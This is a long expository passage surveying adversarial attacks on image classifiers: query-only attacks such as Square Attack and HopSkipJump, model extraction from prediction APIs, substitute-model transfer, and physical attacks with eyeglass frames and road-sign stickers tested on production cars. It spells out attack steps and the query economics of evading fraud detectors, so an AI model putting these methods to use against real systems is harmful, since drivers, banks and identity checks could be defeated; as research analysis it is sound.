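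On ImageNet the required changes are smaller still. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L∞ change of only 0.004, about 1/255, to make Google's Inception v3 network give any wrong label. Newer models trained on far more data are still vulnerable. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on captioned images and classifies an image by choosing the description that fits it best. In *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced its average accuracy over 12 image collections to 0.07%. Under AutoAttack, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.03% in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) and 0.00% in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026). The latter paper found slightly higher accuracy elsewhere, with 16% on one collection and an average of 2.69% over 15.

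*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a partial exception among detectors of AI-generated images built on large pretrained vision models. White-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against detectors built on DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. The study attributes this to the stability of the features that DINOv2 learns. That may be right, but PGD has failed before on models that a better attack then broke, so 62% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

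### Why adversarial images exist

Goodfellow and colleagues thought their linear argument also applied to neural networks. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because they are easier to train, and on this view the same property makes them easy to fool. Their first evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear. They also plotted a network's logits as they moved an image along the attack direction, and the lines were clearly straight over long stretches. Carlini and Wagner later tested 1,000 images from each of two collections and found a correlation above 0.9 between the target class's logit and the distance moved from the original image toward its adversarial version.

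*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but disputed it. It argued instead that adversarial examples arise because the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are made up of exactly linear pieces, so it is possible to count the pieces that a straight path crosses. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. A looser version remains possible, because a line made of many short segments with similar slopes is still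 nearly straight, and Carlini and Wagner's correlation suggests that networks behave this way.

Even the looser version does not explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns do predict the label. They define a feature as any number computed from the image. For an image x with label y, either +1 or −1, a feature f is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average, and *robust* if it stays positive on average after an attacker makes the worst change within the budget. A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn non-robust features as readily as those people recognize, such as ears and tails.

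In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as something else, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, since a clear picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10%, which is chance. It scored 63.3% when the new labels were random. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers, and the new network still scored 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions in 2026 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

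The theory also explains why adversarial images transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an already robust network to filter the non-robust features out of the training images. Ordinary training on the filtered images then produced a fairly robust network. This result has held up less well. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial images.

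Critics have questioned how much the theory covers. Gabriel Goh showed that some of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from traces of visible features that leaked into the alterations, but the effect was small, and leakage doesn't explain the harder version of the experiment well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are much less useful when a network learns without labels, so their apparent usefulness may depend on one style of training.

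Preetum Nakkiran raised the most serious objection by making adversarial images that fool one network and no others. A network trained on such images learns almost nothing. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, it scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% in the harder version. These images do seem to be bugs. To find out how common they are, Crawford and colleagues tested each successful adversarial image on four more networks with the same design and training but different random starting weights. They counted the images that moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. These made up 64.3% of the successful images at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

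Both sides therefore seem to be right, because an attacker mostly exploits the flaws of one network when the budget is tiny and features that other networks share when it is larger. Images that exploit one network's flaws are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to images made specifically not to transfer, 86% returned to their correct label, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD images.

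Salvatore and colleagues looked for the cause in geometry. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, though even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and training on adversarial images could separately produce both the robustness and the lower dimension.

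A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. An attacker could then affect one feature by slightly changing many others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but was hesitant to extend this to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says superposition may be the main cause, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found the predicted patterns in vision transformers, a common modern design, and concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. The linear spam filters of 2004 support the claim that it is not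 necessary, since they were easy to evade even though they had no hidden features to interfere.

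## Attacks that only query the model

Most white-box attacks need the gradient of the loss, which an outsider can't compute without the model's parameters. But an outsider who can send inputs and read the outputs can estimate the gradient, find adversarial inputs by trial and error, or copy the model and attack the copy. The number of queries matters as much as the success rate, because queries cost money and a service may block an account that sends too many.

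### When the model returns scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by *finite differences*. They raise one input value slightly and query the model, lower it by the same amount and query again, then compare the two losses:

slope for input i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ means that only input i changes. The method takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. An image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO*. Ten steps of PGD would take more than five million queries per image.

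At each step, their own attack picks 128 values at random, estimates the gradient for only those values and changes only them. On ImageNet it also limits the change to a 32 × 32 pattern, which it enlarges to fit the image, so it has only 3,072 values to adjust. In a test on 150 images, it fooled Inception v3 88.9% of the time within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries per image. The average L2 change was 1.20, about three times what Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed but still too small for people to notice. The researchers then tried to get the label "grand piano" for a picture of a bagel that had resisted the attack. With some refinements, they succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries.

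Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on gradients altogether and used random search. For an L∞ budget, their attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose again, for each colour, whether to raise or lower the whole square by ε.
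3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduced the correct label's lead over its closest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with other squares, which get smaller on a fixed schedule, until the model gets the image wrong or the queries run out.

Each query tests a change to many pixels at once, and the attacker only needs to know whether the change helped. Squares work well because the early layers of most image networks process small square patches, and a solid square fills more of these patches than scattered pixels do. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged 73 queries with squares and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels independently.

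The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Model | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 at least half the time. The budget was generous, though, allowing changes of almost 13 steps out of 255, whereas a white-box attacker needs a change of only about one step on Inception v3. The attack also did less well under an L2 budget of 5, where it averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 7.1% of images.

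An attacker who can only query a model sometimes does better than one with full access. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks, but gave the attacker an L2 budget of 2.5 instead. Square Attack, which only queries the model, left it with 2.4% accuracy. PGD left it with 36.0%, even when run from 100 random starting points, because PGD relies on the model's gradients and these were misleading.

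### When the model returns only a label

Finite differences don't work when the model returns only labels, because a tiny change to an input almost never changes its label. Label-only attacks, also called decision-based attacks, therefore start with an input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original input.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first attack that worked on large image classifiers using only the predicted label. This Boundary Attack starts from random noise or, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, from a real picture with that label. At each step it moves the image a short way in a random direction without changing its distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer. It keeps the move only if the model still gives the wrong label. It also adjusts the size of the sideways moves so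 that about half succeed.

The Boundary Attack's finished images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks, but on ResNet-50 it used an average of 1.2 million predictions, compared with 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient computations for Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop much sooner. In one example, the image looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still classified it as a Dalmatian. Defensive distillation, which stops some white-box attacks by hiding the gradient, made little difference, as the changes needed on a distilled CIFAR-10 network were about 1.5 times as large as on an ordinary one.

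Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet ones. For most images, the typical change per pixel was at least 100 times larger, and it sometimes left visible noise. The researchers showed five examples for each model and gave no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work on a commercial service.

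The Boundary Attack wastes many queries, because it learns nothing from the moves it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of every answer. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Search along the line between the misclassified image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary between labels.
2. Add many small random changes to that point, 100 of them in the first round, and query each result. Average the changes, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the rest as negative. The average points roughly along the gradient.
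3. Move in that direction, halving the step if the model no longer gives a wrong label, and return to step 1.

This table compares the two attacks by median L2 distance from the original, when any wrong label counts as a success. Both target models are ResNets.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, Boundary | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
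| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded on about half the images with 1,000 queries and a budget of 16/255. Getting a particular wrong label was much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median distance on ImageNet was still 10.95, compared with 0.84 for any wrong label. Researchers have kept reducing the number of queries, and *ADBA* (2024) reports beating four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

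Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, so a thousand queries is not many for such a service. But a card thief can risk only a few refused payments, which makes a thousand queries far too many. Roughly half the points that HopSkipJump tests around the boundary fall on the side the model classifies correctly, and a fraud detector would refuse each of those payments.

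### Copying a simple model exactly

Instead of spending queries on each input, an attacker can spend them on copying the model, which researchers call *model extraction*. The easiest model to copy is logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability p. The score is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chooses x and the model returns p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and intercept b. A model with d features has d weights and one intercept, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

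For example, a model might have two features, with weights of 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the weights or the intercept sends three queries.

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the last two equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The table shows rounded probabilities, but an attacker who had only the rounded values would still get 2.000 and −0.996.

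In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used queries to copy logistic regression models trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same label as its target on all tested inputs. At Google's price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The cost depends only on the number of features, so copying a model trained on millions of expensive records costs the same as copying one with as many features trained on a few hundred.

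The researchers then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. The tests therefore show what the services' interfaces allowed, but not that anyone had stolen a customer's model.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
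| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their targets on every tested input. Copying the digit model took 650 queries because it has 650 parameters: 64 weights and an intercept for each of its ten labels.

Decision trees need a different method. A tree sorts an input by a series of tests, such as whether an amount is above 500, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with a label and a confidence score. The scores usually differ from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can tell which leaf an input has reached. Tramèr and colleagues found the tree's thresholds by changing one feature at a time and noting when the input reached a new leaf. Some services accepted inputs with missing features and answered from partway down the tree, which made the search faster.

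Small neural networks could also be copied, though not exactly. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that matched it on 94.3% of random inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.99%. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, without confidence scores, their copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of inputs but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Matching the accuracy or the answers

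A copy can be as accurate as its target without giving the same answers. If the target chooses between two labels and both models are right on 90% of inputs, they always agree if they make the same mistakes, but agree on only 80% of inputs if their mistakes don't overlap. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call the share of matching answers *fidelity*. Someone who copies a model to avoid paying for it wants accuracy and doesn't need the copy to repeat the target's mistakes, while someone planning evasion wants fidelity because they hope to exploit those mistakes.

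The usual way to copy a large network is to have it label a collection of inputs and train a new network on its answers. Jagielski and colleagues had a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images label the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs, then trained a smaller network on the results. The copy ranked the correct label among its top five for 94.3% of test images. The same network reached 93.7% when trained on ImageNet's own labels, and the target reached 97.2%. The copy therefore captured only a small part of the advantage that the target had gained from its billion images.

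They also tried to use fewer queries. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy, and the attacker had its 50,000 training images without the labels. With ordinary training, 250 queries produced a copy with 53.4% accuracy. A method that also learns from the unlabelled images raised this to 88.0%, and with 4,000 queries the copy reached 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% fidelity. This method would be harder to use against a fraud detector, because other people's card payments are much harder for an outsider to get than unlabelled photographs.

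A copy trained this way can match its target only so closely, because networks start from random weights and see their training examples in random order. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a network that recognises small pictures of clothing, and gave the attacker all the target's training data and settings. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial images made for the target and 60.2% of random noise images. Even when the copies used the same random choices as the target, agreement on test images rose only to 93.7%, because the hardware introduced small differences. Copies are therefore least faithful on unusual inputs, which are the ones an evader cares about.

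### Exact copies of neural networks and tree ensembles

An attacker can avoid this limit by calculating a network's weights instead of training a copy. This works on networks built from *ReLU* neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass positive input on unchanged. If an attacker moves an input along a straight line and plots the network's output, the graph consists of straight segments joined at bends. Each bend is a point where one neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope there gives that neuron's weights up to their scale and sign. Jagielski and colleagues used these bends to recover networks with one hidden layer. They found a bend for every neuron, worked out the signs with further queries, and solved for the second layer with ordinary algebra. The attack required raw logits with 64-bit precision, which few services return.

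An attacker can't recover a ReLU network's original parameters exactly from queries alone. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions with any number of queries. At best, an attacker can get a network that gives the same answer as the original to every input. Jagielski and colleagues call this *functionally equivalent* extraction. They also proved that some specially constructed networks need impractically many queries, so no method can copy every network efficiently.

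Cryptographers have since worked on the problem, treating a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described the first attack of this kind that needs only labels. The attack recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A few weeks later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced a faster method, which recovered nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers.

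In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack has to observe each neuron switching on or off, but some neurons are almost always on. Finding an input that switches one of these off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, and a single neuron missing from the copy can stop the attack. They proposed recovering such neurons indirectly, from their effects on later layers. Work on the problem continued in 2026 with *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, which covers image networks whose design the attacker doesn't know. The networks in the 2024 demonstrations were small by commercial standards. By comparison, the classifier trained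 on Instagram images has 193 million parameters.

Exact copying is also possible for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees, if the service gives a suitable *counterfactual explanation* for each decision. Such an explanation tells a person what would have changed the outcome, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $3,000 higher. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume that the service always returns the smallest change that would alter the decision, so the change ends exactly at one of the model's thresholds. In their example with two features, the attacker asks about the point (0.5, 0.5) and gets back (0.5, 0.4), so there is a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker divides the space there and repeats the process in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every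 input in it has the same label.

The method produced perfect copies of decision trees with far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack. It also copied random forests, a common type of ensemble, but Khouna and colleagues tested these on only one dataset, which had five features. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature, so ten thresholds on each of ten features could require around ten billion queries. The attacker must also be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a region of their choice, which is much more than a loan applicant gets. A bank has little reason to offer any such explanation to someone whose payment it suspects is fraudulent.

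### Attacking through a substitute

An outsider with a copy of the model, called a *substitute model*, can run white-box attacks on it and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real model. An adversarial example *transfers* if it also fools the real model. The researchers who got past Proofpoint's email filter used this method. Training the substitute takes one set of queries, whereas HopSkipJump needs thousands of new queries for every image. The substitute method would suit a card thief who could get enough labelled payments for training.

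Many of the examples this approach produces don't transfer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own attack, which queries the target directly. The table shows both attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, querying the target | 100% | 96.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method on a substitute | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on a substitute | 25.3% | 5.3% |

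The 76.1% is less impressive than it looks, because the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel by up to 0.4, or 102 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. But the comparison may also understate how well substitutes work, because training started from only 150 images and the researchers were proposing a rival attack. They did give the substitute the same architecture as the target, though, and expected worse results from an attacker who had to guess it. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples built to fool several substitutes at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings.

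An example is more likely to transfer if it goes well past the substitute's boundary. The smallest successful change only just crosses that boundary, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore required the wrong label to win by a wide margin on the substitute, which made the average L2 change 2.97, compared with 0.20 for their direct attack. Transfer is also more likely when the change exploits patterns that both models have learned rather than a flaw in the substitute alone. Using several substitutes helps because a change that works on all of them is unlikely to depend on a flaw in just one. Attacks that aim for a chosen label transfer badly because the target may give the image a different wrong label.

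A more faithful substitute should also help, as Jagielski and colleagues argue. But their copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images and only 67.1% of adversarial ones, so agreement on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how well a substitute will work.

The perturbation budget also affects transfer. Crawford and colleagues found that images exploiting only one network's flaws were common at 1/255 but almost disappeared at 8/255. All the networks in that test had the same design and training, so an outsider who has to guess the design and find their own data should expect less transfer.

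## Physical objects and image systems in use

The attacks described so far feed a model the exact numbers the attacker computed, which is realistic when the attacker uploads an image file. But someone who wants to fool a face scanner at a door, or a car camera that reads road signs, controls only the face or the sign. The owner's camera turns it into pixels, and the attack must still work after that step.

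### Attacks that survive a camera

In an early test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016) printed ordinary and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and measured the *destruction rate*, the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the classifier in the photograph. Adversarial images could still fool the classifier when the phone was pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks.

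The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where the attacker has to match each tiny change in a pixel to the sign of that pixel's weight. If the camera is a little further away or off to one side, the changes land on pixels with different weights. In the worst case for the attacker, about half of the changes then push the score the wrong way, and the total shift is no larger than random noise would cause.

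Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem by making the camera part of the calculation. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for an image x′ that maximises

E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of viewing distance, dimmer light or camera noise, so t(x′) is the image the classifier receives. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label y*, and E is the average over all the transformations. The second term penalises visible changes, using the distance d between the altered and original images in a colour space where distance roughly matches what people perceive, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker then runs PGD, but at every step draws a new batch of random transformations, applies each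 one to the current image and averages the resulting gradients.

Averaging the logarithms favours changes that work from every angle. Suppose one pattern gives the chosen label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 60% from both. The first averages −2.31 and the second −0.51, so the attack selects the second.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on 1,000 ImageNet images. They assigned each image a random wrong label as its target and tested it under 1,000 random transformations. Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They then added the printer's colour errors to the transformations, 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface patterns, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball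 an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The more kinds of variation an attack has to tolerate, the larger the change it needs, so physical attacks are usually visible. Researchers have tried to make these visible changes look harmless.

### Eyeglass frames and road signs

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems misidentify the wearer. They distinguished *dodging*, in which the system identifies the wearer as any other person, from *impersonation*, in which it identifies them as one particular person. Three of the researchers wore the frames. The team took a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities and retrained its last layers to recognise these three researchers, using about 40 pictures per person. One version recognised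 10 people and the other 143, and both were about 97% accurate on ordinary pictures.

All three researchers had full knowledge of the networks and dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Their success at impersonation varied more, with one man passing as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of attempts and another as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) later raised the average success rate for impersonation from 31% to about 70% by training a second neural network to produce inconspicuous designs.

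Indoor face recognition is fairly easy to attack because the light, distance and angle vary little. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, chose road signs because a camera in a moving car sees them from constantly changing positions. Their method combined simulated transformations with real photographs of signs, since simulations can miss subtle physical effects. An attacker can't repaint the scenery behind a sign, so a mask confined the changes to the sign's surface. Printers can't reproduce every colour, so the method added a penalty for each colour in the pattern, equal to the product of its distances from all the printable colours, which is zero if the printer can produce the colour exactly.

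The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built, again with full knowledge of the models. In the stationary test, they photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the driving test, they filmed a sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave it the chosen speed-limit label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position.

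| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs, US stop sign | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |

These results attracted wide press coverage, but the classifiers saw only pictures that the researchers had cropped to the sign by hand. A car needs a *detector*, which has to find the sign in a street scene as well as identify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from an early version of the study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons. A detector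 rarely draws its box exactly around the sign, so the pattern reaches the classifying step shifted and rescaled. Cropping by hand removes most of this variation. The two classifiers also worked on pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, which may leave an attacker fewer pixels to change.

Random cropping weakened Eykholt and colleagues' attack but did not stop it. The share of stationary pictures that got the chosen label fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, but at least 90% still got some wrong label. In December 2017, two months after Lu and colleagues' paper, Eykholt's team described an improved version of the attack that fooled the YOLO detector. Lu and colleagues had claimed only that nobody had yet shown such an attack, not that detectors were immune.

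### Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Some studies have attacked commercial systems rather than detectors running on a researcher's computer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign reader, in real driving conditions and without access to the model. But success against one system is weak evidence about others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, reported the first large comparison across commercial cars.

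The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs. They reproduced the three published attacks that had the best evidence of transfer, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. All three are meant to stop a car from recognising a sign. The researchers designed stickers using two substitute models, attached them to real signs, and drove each car past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

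The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and type of sign, each tried three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Eykholt and colleagues' method produced one of the two successes, although its published transfer rate was only 18.9%, so at least one popular car was more vulnerable to this method than the academic models had been.

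Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the missing sign. These cars remember a sign until they have passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide it has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If the approach to a sign contains m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and remember it, and p is the attack's success rate in each stretch, then

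hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

If the success rate is 50% in each of five stretches, hiding works 3.1% of the time and a fake sign works 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements of the three hiding attacks on academic models, with full access to each model.

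| Attack | Average success per video frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| A 2019 attack (SIB) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| A 2022 attack (FTE) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formulas probably understate an attacker's chance of hiding a sign, because they treat the stretches as independent. A pattern that works at 20 metres is more likely than average to work at 15. Memory also can't explain all the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that both attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' models and the substitutes must have mattered too, but the manufacturers keep the cars' models secret.

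The tests may also understate how well hiding works in traffic. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance at which it first detects a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so it has far fewer chances to detect the sign. The sample was also small, with three runs per combination, all on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

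The biggest gap in the car tests is that they didn't include fake signs. The 2019 attack can either hide a real sign or make a model detect a fake one. In the same study's calculations, the fake-sign version transferred to other models 64.2% of the time and the hiding version only 12.4%. The car tests are good evidence that published stickers rarely hide a sign from a production car, but they don't show whether a printed poster could make a car detect a sign that isn't there. The same memory that protects a car against hiding would help that attack.

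### What actual attackers have done

These attackers were all researchers, and evidence about real attackers is patchier. The company ID.me checks faces against identity documents for several US state agencies that pay unemployment benefits. According to the NIST catalogue, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when pandemic relief had made benefit fraud lucrative. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used *deepfakes*, which are synthetic or altered faces made with AI. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

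The 80,000 attempts are only those ID.me noticed, so they don't give a success rate, and the catalogue does not separate deepfakes from cruder tricks. None of the methods it lists involves a computed pattern like the one on the eyeglass frames. A face matcher that accepts a convincing deepfake of the right person is working correctly, so making it robust to small pixel changes would not stop the attack. The owner needs a separate check that a live person is in front of the camera. Sharif and colleagues noted in 2016 that such checks could largely stop masks and downloaded photographs, but synthetic video has improved greatly since then.

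Attackers alter images on phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another well-known site to steal passwords. Many phishing detectors compare a page's logo or a screenshot of it with those of real brands. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied pages that a security company's working detector had been unsure about and had passed to human analysts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. According to NIST, the team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which are decades-old techniques, and the team found no sign of optimisation.

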